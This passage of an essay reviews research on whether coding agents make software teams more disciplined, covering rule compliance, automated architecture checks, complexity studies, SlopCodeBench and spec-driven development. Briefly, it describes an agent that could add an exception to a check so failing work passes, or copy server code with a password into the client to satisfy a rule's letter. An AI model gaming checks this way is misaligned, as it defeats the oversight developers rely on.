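Cai and colleagues offer the best evidence that changing a rule is associated with a change in real code. They took 160 rules that developers had added or revised and had a language model judge whether the commits around each change complied with the rule. Average compliance was 49% before the change and 72% after it. It peaked at 76% in the commit that changed the rule and fell to about 65% within four or five commits. Some of the improvement is probably the developers' own work, since someone who decides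 on a new rule will often fix the code at the same time. The study also had no comparison group of unchanged rules. For the few architecture rules among the 160, compliance rose by only about 3 points, from an already fairly high 72%.

### Turning the rule into a check

An ordinary program can enforce the client rule without interpreting its purpose. In outline, it would do this:

```
For each file in src/client/:
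    For each import in that file:
        Find the file that the import refers to.
        If that file is in src/server/, report an error.
```

Tools that enforce such rules existed long before coding agents, and some context files mention that one of these tools enforces a rule. Somebody still has to configure the tool, and in doing so settle questions that the English sentence left open. One is whether the client may import a type, such as a description of what an order contains, if it is removed before the code reaches the browser. Another is whether a client file may import a shared file that itself imports from the server. The outline above would miss this indirect route, although it could leak the password just as easily.

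Agents have made this translation easier. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that reads a context file and writes the checks itself. It first splits the file at its headings, because an instruction's scope often depends on them. For example, "Use pytest" under "Backend" and then "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model rewrites each instruction as a complete sentence that includes this scope and decides how to enforce it. Another model then writes the checks.

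The method depends on the kind of rule. Sharma illustrates this with the instructions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor:

| Kind of rule | Example | How ContextCov enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never run `npm run compile` | Blocks the command and tells the agent what to do instead |
| Code style | Leave out unnecessary brackets around a parameter | Searches the structure of the code for the pattern |
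| Architecture, from files and imports | Only certain subfolders may exist in the main application folder | Examines file paths and a map of which files import which |
| Architecture, from purpose | Do not use another component's stored settings just to change that component | Has a language model read the change and issue a warning |

The client rule belongs in the third row. Rules in the fourth row are harder to check because import patterns don't reveal violations, and the model that judges them can make mistakes. ContextCov therefore only warns about possible violations of these rules and leaves the decision open.

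Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. With its error messages, agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints, compared with 67.0% when they only had the written instructions and 50.3% when a language model reflected on the work. The code worked about as well as before. Some improvement is expected when a program points to the exact line an agent got wrong and lets it try again, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the non-compliance is easy to repair once detected.

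Complying with a check is only useful if the check tests the rule that the developer intended. In Ghimire and Damian's study, a language model also translated dependency rules into a form that a program could test. The program flagged 51 rules as broken from the start, and in 15 of these cases the translation didn't match the written rule or left out an exception stated in it. Mistranslations were rare among the rules that the code followed. If a team installed such checks without reading them, many of its first alarms would therefore be false. In response, an agent might rewrite good code, or a developer might switch the check off.

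Checks also miss real violations. Ghimire and Damian cite a comparison in which ten tools detected, on average, 77% of the dependencies in the test code. An agent can also follow the rule as written but defeat its purpose. If it copies the server's database code, including the password, into `src/client/`, the check passes because there is no forbidden import. A reviewer who knows why the rule exists would probably notice, so the check doesn't entirely replace someone who understands the design.

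### Running the check on every change

A check that developers run only when they remember to isn't much better than a written rule. Teams usually solve this problem with continuous integration, in which a shared computer runs all the checks on each proposed change and can block any that fail. People still decide which checks can block a change and who may grant an exception.

The client already has forty violations, so the new check would fail on its first day. The team can fix all forty first, or list them as known exceptions and block only new ones. Listing them is usually more practical, but anyone in a hurry, or an agent with permission to edit the project, could then add a forty-first exception because that is easier than redesigning a feature. The team can prevent this by requiring a person to approve any change to the exceptions or the check. *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes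 a framework built on a similar principle, with tests that the agent isn't allowed to alter.

Experience from before coding agents suggests that it matters whether a check blocks violations. Ghimire and Damian cite one study in which an architecture check ran in continuous integration and developers fixed the violations it found before each release. In another, at an industrial firm, fewer than half of the violations a tool detected were gone after four months, and the architects often changed the model of the design instead of the code. Agents might improve on this record by reducing the effort of repairs, as Palmieri says they do for small clean-ups. So far there is little sign of this for dependency rules. Ghimire and Damian found 29 commits that removed a forbidden import. Only two had a trace of an agent, when about seven would be expected if agents made repairs as often as people.

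It is also an open question whether stricter enforcement produces better software. *Introducing Consort* argues for enforcement but treats this as a hypothesis, and proposes an experiment that would vary only how strictly the rules are enforced, with the same agent and task. The outcome would depend partly on how good the rules are, because a check enforces a bad boundary between two parts of a system as firmly as a good one. Developers may also be slow to question a bad boundary once every change passes the check.

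Developers can learn less about a system's design when an agent handles the errors from automatic checks. When people wrote the code, whoever imported from the server got the error message and had to find out why the import was wrong. Now an agent gets the message, moves the code and tries again, and the developer may see only the finished change. The shop is safer than when the rule depended on a senior colleague's memory, but a junior developer could work on it for a year without learning that the boundary exists, unless she reads the rule or has to change the check.

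### Whether teams now have more checks

If agents push teams towards discipline, teams that adopt them should end up with more tests, stricter types or more import checks than they would otherwise have had. No study appears to have measured this. Krenzel and Palmieri describe checks that individual engineers added, but their accounts don't show how often this happens.

Context files themselves are weak evidence of how much teams test, because a team can write a demand without meeting it. Most of the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled covered testing, and the rules that Cai and colleagues collected include demands such as testing more than 80% of the code. Somewhat more encouragingly, compliance with testing rules rose by 53 points after developers added or revised them, one of the largest increases in the study. But this result covers only a handful of rules, over a few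 commits each, and doesn't show how much testing those projects would have done without agents.

Developers may also be moving some rules from written instructions into automatic tools. They rarely changed security rules, but 13 of the 21 changes that Cai and colleagues found were deletions, and performance rules showed the same pattern. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers gave up on vague instructions and relied on automatic scanners and tests instead. But the researchers didn't check whether the projects had added scanners or tests, so the developers may have deleted the rules without replacing them.

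Researchers could settle much of this by using public project histories to compare how checks changed in projects that adopted agents and in similar projects that didn't. The comparison group matters because developers were already adopting stricter tools for other reasons. Researchers could also plant a fault in each project, such as a client file that imports from the server, and see whether anything stops it. This would be more informative than counting tests, which would be misleading because an agent can produce forty in a few minutes, as Ana's did.

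## Whether codebases become better or worse organised

Using agents should make code better organised if it pushes developers to write documentation, rules and checks, and worse organised if it leads them to give up their judgement about design. Researchers have compared hundreds of open-source projects before and after the projects adopted AI tools, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measured.

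### What the measures capture

The simplest measure is duplication, the share of lines that repeat code from elsewhere in the project. SonarQube, a program that scans code for faults, usually counts a block as a duplicate if it repeats at least ten statements or 100 tokens (names, symbols and other small units). If three pages of the online shop each have their own copy of the discount calculation, a developer who changes the discount has to find all three. The measure misses a calculation that an agent has written in three different ways, though those versions are at least as hard to keep consistent.

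Complexity metrics measure how hard code is to follow. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so every "if" adds one. Cognitive complexity adds more for conditions inside other conditions. Neither metric shows whether the complexity is necessary. A function that handles many countries' sales taxes may score badly because the tax rules are complicated. A project's total complexity also rises whenever someone adds code, even if the new code is simple.

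Coupling is the extent to which parts of a system depend on each other. One standard measure is a part's instability:

I = Ce / (Ca + Ce)

Here Ce is the number of other parts it depends on, and Ca is the number that depend on it. A part with a value near 1 is fairly safe to change because little else relies on it. Architectural smells are recurring faults in the pattern of these dependencies. Arcan, a tool that analyses Java code, looks for four of them:

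| Smell | What it means | Example in the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic dependency | Parts depend on each other in a circle | Orders use payments, and payments use orders |
| Hub-like dependency | One part uses many others, and many others use it | Every feature goes through one "shop manager" |
| Unstable dependency | A part relies on one that is less stable than itself | Payments rely on an experimental discount feature |
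| God component | One part is too large and does too much | One package handles orders, refunds, stock and email |

Some of the smells Arcan reports are false alarms, but a more important limitation is that it has no information about the design the developers wanted. If one file in the shop's client imports database code from the server, the password may leak even though the project contains no cycle, hub or oversized part for Arcan to report.

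Tidy code, like Ana's documents and tests, may be the agent's work, in which case it is weak evidence of what the developer understands. Messy code doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding either. Ben may understand exactly why his order code is a mess and leave it alone because the shop is closing next year. Deteriorating code is some evidence that nobody exercised judgement about its design, but the developers may have lacked time rather than ability.

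### Architecture in Java projects that adopted agents

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, counted architectural smells in 74 open-source Java projects over the six months before and the six months after the projects adopted coding agents. They identified adoption from context files and similar settings, or from commits that named an AI tool as co-author. Code tends to get messier with age even without AI, so they also followed 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agents when selected.

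Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. If code smells rose by 10% among adopters and by 8% in the comparison group over the same months, the estimated effect of agents would be only about 2%. This removes trends that affect both groups equally and lasting differences between them, such as one team always having written tidier code. The method assumes that the groups would have changed in parallel without agents. They did so before adoption, which makes this assumption more plausible. But if a team started a major rewrite in the same month that it adopted an agent, the method could not separate the two effects.

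The number of smells rose by 1.1% relative to the comparison group, which could easily be chance (p = 0.82). Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because about the same number of smells was spread over more code, not because the architecture improved. The adopters' code had grown by 12.8% relative to the comparison group.

This is good evidence against a rapid collapse of architecture, but the margin of error runs from an 8% fall in smells to an 11% rise. Most of the smells counted were cyclic dependencies, which averaged 333 per project, while the other types averaged fewer than ten each. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, but this could be chance because Larsen and Moghaddam tested four types of smell. They also lost 29 of their original 180 projects, many of them large projects that Arcan could not process. If Nedelcu is right that a bad architecture can take months or years to show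 its effects, six months may be too short to see any damage.

### Complexity inside the code

Studies of complexity have found clearer deterioration. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to compare 806 projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 that did not. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) then studied projects that began accepting changes from agents, mostly in mid-2025, and separated those that had already used an AI code editor from those that had not. Both studies also counted SonarQube's warnings about likely faults.

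| Study | Adopting projects | Amount of code | Complexity or smells | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 806, Cursor | Lines added up 29% | Complexity up 42% | Up 30% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, no earlier AI editor | 401, agents | Lines added up 77% | Complexity up 35% | Up 18% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, earlier AI editor | 117, agents | Lines added down 6%, which could be chance | Complexity up 43% | Up 19%, which could be chance |
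| Larsen and Moghaddam | 74 in Java, agents | Total code up 13% | Smells up 1%, which could be chance | Not measured |

Neither study found a clear change in duplication, so copying and pasting doesn't seem to explain the extra complexity. Part of the explanation is that bigger projects have more complexity and more warnings. When He and colleagues used a different model to account closely for growth in the code, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank from 42% to about 9%. They take the remaining effect as strong evidence that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex.

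Projects that had already used an AI editor added no more code than their comparison group but still became much more complex, so growth can't easily explain the increase. However, their complexity had begun to diverge from the comparison group's two months before the first recorded agent contribution. Something other than the agent, perhaps the editor, may account for some of the rise.

The findings on complexity and architecture may both be right. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that AI tools write more complicated code inside each part of a system while keeping to the boundaries between parts. An agent might put a 200-line discount function full of nested conditions in exactly the right folder, which would raise the shop's complexity without adding an architectural smell. An earlier study they cite found that about a third of static-analysis warnings never occurred alongside any such smell.

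But the projects also differed in age and language. The Java projects were about six years old on average, while the projects that adopted Cursor were under three and mostly used TypeScript or Python. An agent working in an older project can copy the established structure, but in a new project it may help create that structure. Researchers could separate these explanations by taking both kinds of measurement in the same projects, including new ones.

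### Whether context files protect the code

These averages may hide large differences between teams. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the projects from Agarwal and colleagues' study, grouping them by whether they contained instructions or settings for AI tools, such as a context file. Their main comparison is between 182 projects with such files and 214 without, none of which had previously used an AI editor.

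After projects adopted agents, complexity rose by 53% in those without the files and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively, while duplication rose by about 15% in both groups. Monthly lines added rose by 69% in projects with the files and 48% in those without, so writing less code does not explain the smaller increases in complexity and warnings.

A context file could plausibly cause such a difference. If it tells agents to run a code checker before finishing, SonarQube will probably report fewer problems. But careful teams may also be more likely to write context files. The projects with files were more popular and busier, with a median of 389 pull requests (proposed changes), compared with 87 for those without. Difference-in-differences accounts for some teams having always written better code, but not for some teams responding better to agents. A team that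 reads an agent's work closely and rejects convoluted changes would end up with simpler code whether or not it had a context file. Careful teams might also use more capable models.

The timing makes it even harder to credit the files with any benefit. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified each project by the files it contained in November 2025, at the end of the study. Only about seven of the 182 projects with files (3.8%) had committed one before the month they adopted agents. As they point out, the files would look less useful than they are if teams wrote them because their code was deteriorating. The files could also look more useful than they are, because developers whose agents are working well have more reason to write instructions for them.

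The gap between the groups is also statistically weak. The rise in complexity is statistically significant in each group, but the published standard errors suggest that a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. That figure is rough because both groups share the same comparison projects. Adding the projects that had used an AI editor earlier narrows the gap in complexity to 54% against 36% and nearly removes the gap in warnings.

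Results from He and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They identified Cursor users by their committed configuration files, so all 806 adopters would count as having instructions or settings for AI. The complexity of the adopters' code still rose by 42%. Cursor's models were weaker in 2024, which could explain why the files helped less, but having a file evidently wasn't enough to keep the code simple.

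Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present their results as a source of hypotheses, not proof that context files work, but they do advise teams to commit rules and coding standards early. The advice is easy to follow and probably sensible, since architecture documents helped models to follow an intended design in small experiments. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give context files to a randomly chosen half of projects before their agents start work.

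### What happens when agents extend their own code

In real projects, people decide which of an agent's changes to accept. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do without that supervision. Its 36 programming problems are divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code, then extends it to two more languages, then to more elaborate kinds of search, and eventually to Go, Rust and Java. At each step it receives only the new requirements and its own earlier code. If it wrote the first version for Python alone, it has to work around that decision or undo it.

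Orlanski and colleagues measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They first give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the total mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. A 100-line function with a complexity of 16 has a mass of 160. Eight 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 have a mass of 20 each, or 160 in total. A program of these nine functions has an erosion of 0.5. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code.

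Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It wrote nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options, when one shared function would have been enough. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of those projects, so people's code deteriorates too, but less often and more slowly.

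Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grew about five times faster in the agents' code than in the human projects. The calculation compares a benchmark step, which adds a whole feature, with the interval between randomly sampled commits in a human project, which may contain much less or much more work. The agents also started small programs from nothing, while most of the human projects were established. And the patterns of wasteful code came partly from faults that people had noticed in agents' work, so the measure may not count some of the ways humans waste lines. The comparison supports the claim that unsupervised agents let code deteriorate, but the exact multiples are much less reliable.

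In their standard instructions, Orlanski and colleagues told agents that meeting the specification was "all you need to do." When they instead told GPT-5.5 to avoid oversized functions and wordy code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Telling it to plan first and reorganise its code at the end lowered its erosion to 0.29. Across the three models tested, both approaches mostly improved the initial code without slowing its later decline.

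Newer models write less wasteful code but still tend to concentrate complexity. In November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page included these results:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Steps fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
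| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Verbosity is now close to the human average of 0.19, but even the lowest erosion score here is well above 0.34. Both models that appear twice had lower erosion with more reasoning effort. The scores are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether newer models' code deteriorates more slowly. The site lists more patterns of wasteful code than the original paper and apparently mixes runs with different instructions, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the verbosity scores don't fit a study cited by Ghimire and Damian, which found that more capable models tend to write more bloated and tightly coupled code.

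Agents can also repair a bad structure. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents rewrote the live collaboration system of a document tool that kept crashing. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, while the two senior engineers who did the same job scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 33.5. This was one rewrite of one system, but it suggests that the best agents may be much better at a deliberate redesign, once someone notices that the system needs it, than at keeping code tidy while they add features.

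### Whether the next developer has more trouble

Complexity scores matter mainly because complex code is supposed to be harder to change. The most direct way to test whether AI-assisted code is harder to change is to have a new developer change it. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) set out the plan for such a trial before it began, and defined maintainability mainly as how easily a new developer can add features.

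*Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some wrote code either with or without an AI assistant, and others then each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in how long the second group took, or in the quality of their code, based on whether the original solution was written with AI.

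This is stronger evidence than a complexity score because it directly measures how hard inherited code is to work with, and random assignment makes it unlikely that differences in how careful teams are explain the result. It counts against the idea that AI-assisted code is generally a burden to whoever inherits it. But the trial tested assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor on a limited task, and its authors name bloated code as a risk that still needs study. A developer who has no trouble with one inherited AI-assisted feature might still struggle with a year of agents' work, including thousands of lines that nobody read closely.

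He and colleagues' results suggest that harm builds up over time. When a project's complexity or number of warnings rose, its developers tended to add less code the following month. This finding comes from a statistical model of real projects, not an experiment, and developers may add less code for good reasons, such as spending the month on repairs. It is still compatible with the trial, because the harm may be small after one extra feature but large after fifty.

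Agents now do much of this maintenance, and what makes code hard for them may differ from what makes it hard for people. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a step more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. But erosion had almost no correlation with whether an agent passed the next step (-0.02) and only a weak one with that step's cost (0.17). Code length correlated more strongly with both (-0.21 and 0.50). A team that leaves all maintenance to agents may therefore have little reason to break up a tangled function until a developer has to read it.

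## Planning, supervising and reasoning about design

Developers who no longer write the code might still become better at designing it. When Ana asks an agent to add refunds to the online shop, she doesn't have to remember how to call the bank's payment service. She can spend that time deciding whether customers may return part of an order, who must approve large refunds, and whether the refund code belongs with orders or payments. According to the discipline claim, months of such decisions will train her to think more abstractly about systems than she did when she wrote code all day.

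For this to work, Ana has to keep making the planning decisions, put some of the time she saves into them, and think them through herself instead of asking the agent for a plan. That practice then has to make her a better designer. There is fairly good evidence that developers keep making most of the planning decisions, much weaker evidence that they think harder about them, and almost none on whether they get better at design.

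### Who makes the decisions

The largest study of this question is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four prompts, each followed by around ten actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command.

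People who work interactively with an agent still mostly decide what to build. But without an agent, Ana and her colleagues would have made all of the planning decisions, so 70% is a reduction. If a feature involves ten planning decisions and Ana now makes seven of them, she has to plan about 43% more features to make as many decisions as before. She gets more practice at planning only if she plans more features than that.

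It isn't clear that developers do much more planning than before. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that AI tools up to and including autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. If developers make 70% of planning decisions, and those decisions grow in line with projects, developers now make about as many as they used to (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). They make far more if the decisions grow in line with commits. This calculation is very rough, since the two studies cover different people, but the 70% figure is compatible with developers getting no extra practice at planning.

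Some people hand over the planning too. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about eight when the person made most of the execution decisions, so the people who planned least also stepped in least often. Anthropic left out non-interactive sessions, which are a substantial share of use and where people probably decide even less.

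Anthropic counts the choice of programming language as an execution decision rather than a planning one. That seems right for a short script, but for a new product the choice affects for years who can maintain the code. A software architect would probably call some of Claude's execution decisions design decisions.

### Design decisions that agents make without review

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, argue that agents now make many architectural decisions that nobody reviews as architectural decisions. They identify five ways this happens. Different models structure code differently, so choosing a model affects the design. When a tool splits a job among several agents, the split helps determine the boundaries between parts of the system. When the developer has stated no rule, the agent follows patterns from its training data. Templates and projects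 generated from one prompt come with a framework, database and login system already chosen. Finally, the tool often determines how the new system connects to other services.

To illustrate the point, they had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times. The first prompt asked for a chatbot that answered product questions from a prepared list, and the agent wrote 141 lines of code in two files. The second asked for answers in a fixed, checked format, and the agent wrote 472 lines in four files. The third gave the chatbot tools for searching a knowledge base, looking up accounts and passing a customer to a person. The agent wrote 827 lines in six files and included a database, which the prompt, as the paper summarises it, did not ask for.

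Konrad and colleagues describe these as three wordings of the same task, but the prompts asked for different features, and a chatbot that can look up accounts will need more code than one that can't. They present the exercise as an illustration, not as proof. The database is the most informative detail, because a developer could easily plan the chatbot's abilities and end up with a database to support them without having considered the alternatives.

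*Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) followed this up by measuring how much instructions change a system's structure. Of the two architectures it compared, prompting altered only one, while an AI reviewer altered both. Developers who rely on careful prompts may therefore have less control over the design than they think, and adding a second agent to check the first may change the design further.

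Developers say they want to keep such decisions. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), some participants wanted AI to criticise a proposed design as a careful reviewer would, but one insisted that "AI should not settle the final decision." *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a July 2026 discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers. The group broadly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions and write the rules that constrain agents, but they were willing to accept proposals they didn't fully understand when little was at stake. That is sensible, but the choice of a database can look minor at first and be very expensive to reverse once a shop has a million customers.

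Developers can keep control only of the design decisions they notice. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on building two systems with AI, says that vague prompts often produced code that worked locally but lacked necessary structure. The developers had to audit the boundaries between different customer organisations' data and enforce them by hand. This gave them practice in architectural reasoning, but they got it because they already knew that such boundaries should exist.

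### Whether expertise helps people direct an agent

Anthropic's study suggests that it matters who gives agents instructions, which would hardly be the case if agents did all the difficult thinking. The model rated each person's apparent expertise in the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. This expertise is different from coding ability, so an accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if she specified exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and noticed the case it got wrong.

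Anthropic's strictest measure, verified success, required the model to judge that the person had achieved their goal and to find at least one concrete sign of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the person's explicit confirmation. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. These figures compare sessions of the same kind, value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Having a job in software mattered less. In sessions that changed code, people with such jobs reached it 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

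Anthropic concludes that success depends more on understanding the problem than on training in coding. This is plausible, but a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the link between them is partly a product of how they were measured. Someone who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert for asking, and passing tests also count as evidence of success. So does a user saying "yes, that's what I wanted". Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupation, and Anthropic suspects this is partly because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

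Even if its ratings were perfect, the study would not show that directing an agent improves anyone's reasoning. It compares sessions by people with more and less expertise, and doesn't test whether a person's judgement improved after months of using Claude. Most of those with more expertise probably gained it elsewhere, as the accountant did. If anything, the result shows that people would lose something if their judgement weakened, because an agent seems to be much less useful to people without good judgement about the task.

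RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter's summary of another study, reports that more experienced developers were more likely to send the agent a planning message before asking for code, and that people who planned first accepted more of its output. The link between experience and planning was small, at 1.6 percentage points per standard deviation of work experience. It suggests that experience leads people to plan, but doesn't show that planning with agents gives people what they used to get from experience.

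### Where the saved time goes

Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. They asked whether AI led the engineers to spend more or less time on each of six tasks. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code, but time spent on design was nearly unchanged. Among people who rated the tasks both times, the average for design was 2.94 in the first survey and 2.89 in the second, on a scale where 3 means "about the same". If engineers were putting the time they saved into design, this score should have been well above 3.

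The survey didn't define "design", so someone who worked out a system's structure while writing a prompt may not have counted it. But participants don't seem to have felt that AI had made design their full-time work.

The balance did shift from making things towards checking them. Vella and Blincoe subtracted the average rating for designing, writing and refactoring from the average for reviewing, testing and debugging. The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53 over the six months, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.006). The shift was modest, though. Neither average changed significantly on its own, and only a fifth of participants reported both less creation and more verification than before. Activity logs from an earlier study that Vella and Blincoe cite show a similar pattern. After Copilot arrived, the core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code, while their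 output of original code fell by 19%.

Most participants said they spent less time overall on the six tasks. Vella and Blincoe propose that some of the time saved went into what they call supervisory engineering work. This consists of stating intent and supplying context to direct the model, evaluating its output, and correcting that output to fit the existing code. It includes code review but begins before there is any code to review.

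Supervising a model can involve detailed programming decisions. One participant asked the model to track the width of a component on a web page, which worked only after the participant specified which programming mechanism to use and when to take the measurement. Giving those directions took skill and knowledge of how the code should work. Vella and Blincoe note that when participants spoke of "design" or "higher-level thinking", they mostly went on to describe supervision: directing the assistant, evaluating its suggestions and deciding which to keep.

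Their surveys predate most use of agents, which can take on much larger jobs, but more recent sources describe a similar change of role. In *Coding with AI*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) analysed 57 videos in which practitioners described moving from writing code to writing specifications and reviewing, with review becoming the bottleneck. In *More Than Productivity?*, Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026) conclude that agents turn developers from "downstream implementers" into "upstream decision-makers". These findings describe what developers do at work, and developers can take on a more senior role without getting better at the thinking it requires.

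The new role seems to require a lot of skill. In *Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice*, Alencar, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 75 engineers with no more than two years of experience which skills they rely on to use language models well. The technical skills they mentioned most were writing prompts and providing context (30 people), checking output (27), debugging (23) and software architecture (17). Of the non-technical skills, 44 people mentioned critical thinking and 42 mentioned communication.

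Debugging's high place on the list is striking because the developers who used AI to learn a new library fell furthest behind on debugging questions. These engineers were also describing skills their work demands, which it may not teach. Alencar and colleagues counted 41 who reported little or no university teaching on language models or left the question blank.

### Writing a specification before the code

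Some teams now write a specification, which states what the software should do, before an agent writes any code. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes several degrees of this practice, from writing the specification first to treating it as the source of the software and the code as its product. If delegating to agents trains people to plan, the effect should be easiest to see in these teams.

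A specification for refunds might begin like this:

```
Refunds
- A customer can ask for a refund within 30 days of delivery.
- The shop never refunds more than the customer paid.
- If the bank does not reply, the shop may try again,
  but the customer must receive the money only once.
```

Done when a test shows that repeating a request
does not repeat the refund.
```

To write the rule about the amount, Ana has to decide what happens when a customer used a discount code and returns one item out of three. She would have run into this question while coding, but perhaps only after building half of the feature. The rule about the bank is harder to think of in advance. Ben knows about it because he once spent an afternoon debugging a double refund, and Ana, who hasn't, might leave it out.

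*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people use specifications. The researchers interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments and 266 active, popular code repositories. Some interviewees said that drafting a specification clarified their intentions. They found it useful when the agent asked questions or produced a draft they disagreed with, because this exposed decisions they hadn't yet made. One person reads each draft while asking, "is that what I want?"

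But agents drafted most of the specifications, and most people who used the tools either read only parts of a specification or asked another agent to review it. Those who read specifications in full tended to work in organisations where several colleagues reviewed them together. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines of a specification, though people may have discussed the documents elsewhere. A project with a detailed specification for every feature may therefore reflect a lot of human planning or almost none. If Ana's agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, and she only skims the specification, the same misunderstanding can end up in all three.

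Developers also write specifications mostly for large new features, and skip them for bugs, small changes and emergencies. When they write one, they put more effort into planning and less into implementation, as expected under the discipline claim. One interviewee called writing the code "the easiest part right now". But long specifications written by agents can be tiring to read, and some people found that planning just gave them more text to check.

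Agarwal and colleagues found that 77.6% of the specifications they sampled described how to build the software as well as what it should do. Three quarters of those named particular functions, files, data structures or library versions. The makers of the tools generally advise against this. Agarwal and colleagues add that such details go out of date when someone reorganises the code, even if the software should still behave the same way. None of the interviewees mentioned this problem. Users included the details where they thought the agent would otherwise go wrong, or where it couldn't know about a company's internal systems. Many agents wrote these details themselves, so the details don't prove that the developers were thinking about them. Still, the interviews suggest that planning for an agent often involves the code as well as the general design.

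It is also unclear how much specifications affect the result. Most participants thought agents worked more reliably with specifications, but couldn't separate this effect from the improvement in models over the same months. A team on Reddit compared the two approaches and found that working from a specification took about twice as long and used two to three times as much text from the model. After months of using specifications, the team "couldn't prove it improved the code."

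In practice, developers also may not always write specifications before code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects in which agents wrote both specifications and code, found that 14% of the specifications were in the same commit as the code they described. The students or their agents may have written these specifications first and committed both together, or written them after the code. They edited only 12% of the specifications once implementation had begun. Either the original plans were unusually good, or people seldom updated them with what they learned while building the software.

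Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the main benefit comes from developers working out their goals before they delegate, rather than from the agent having a document to read. They propose an experiment in which some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, some write one but withhold it, and some write nothing. If those who withheld their specifications got better results than those who wrote nothing, writing must have helped them direct the work. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and it would not show whether the benefit lasts, since a plan can improve Ana's refund feature without making her better at planning the next feature.

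### Whether people think more when a model writes the code

The discipline claim assumes that people will use the time they save to think. Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, tested something close to this with 20 students who had between three and twelve years of programming experience, nearly all of them studying for a master's degree or a doctorate. Each completed four short Python tasks, two with a chat assistant (GitHub Copilot running GPT-4.1) and two without outside help. Half the students did the two assistant tasks first.

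In each condition, students did one algorithmic task, with limits on the time or memory the program could use, and one system design task, such as building a calendar that handles scheduling conflicts. They had about 15 minutes per task but could take longer. They thought aloud while the researchers recorded them, and every five minutes they got a message asking whether they had just had an "aha" moment. The researchers counted an insight only when they and the student agreed it had happened.

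| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
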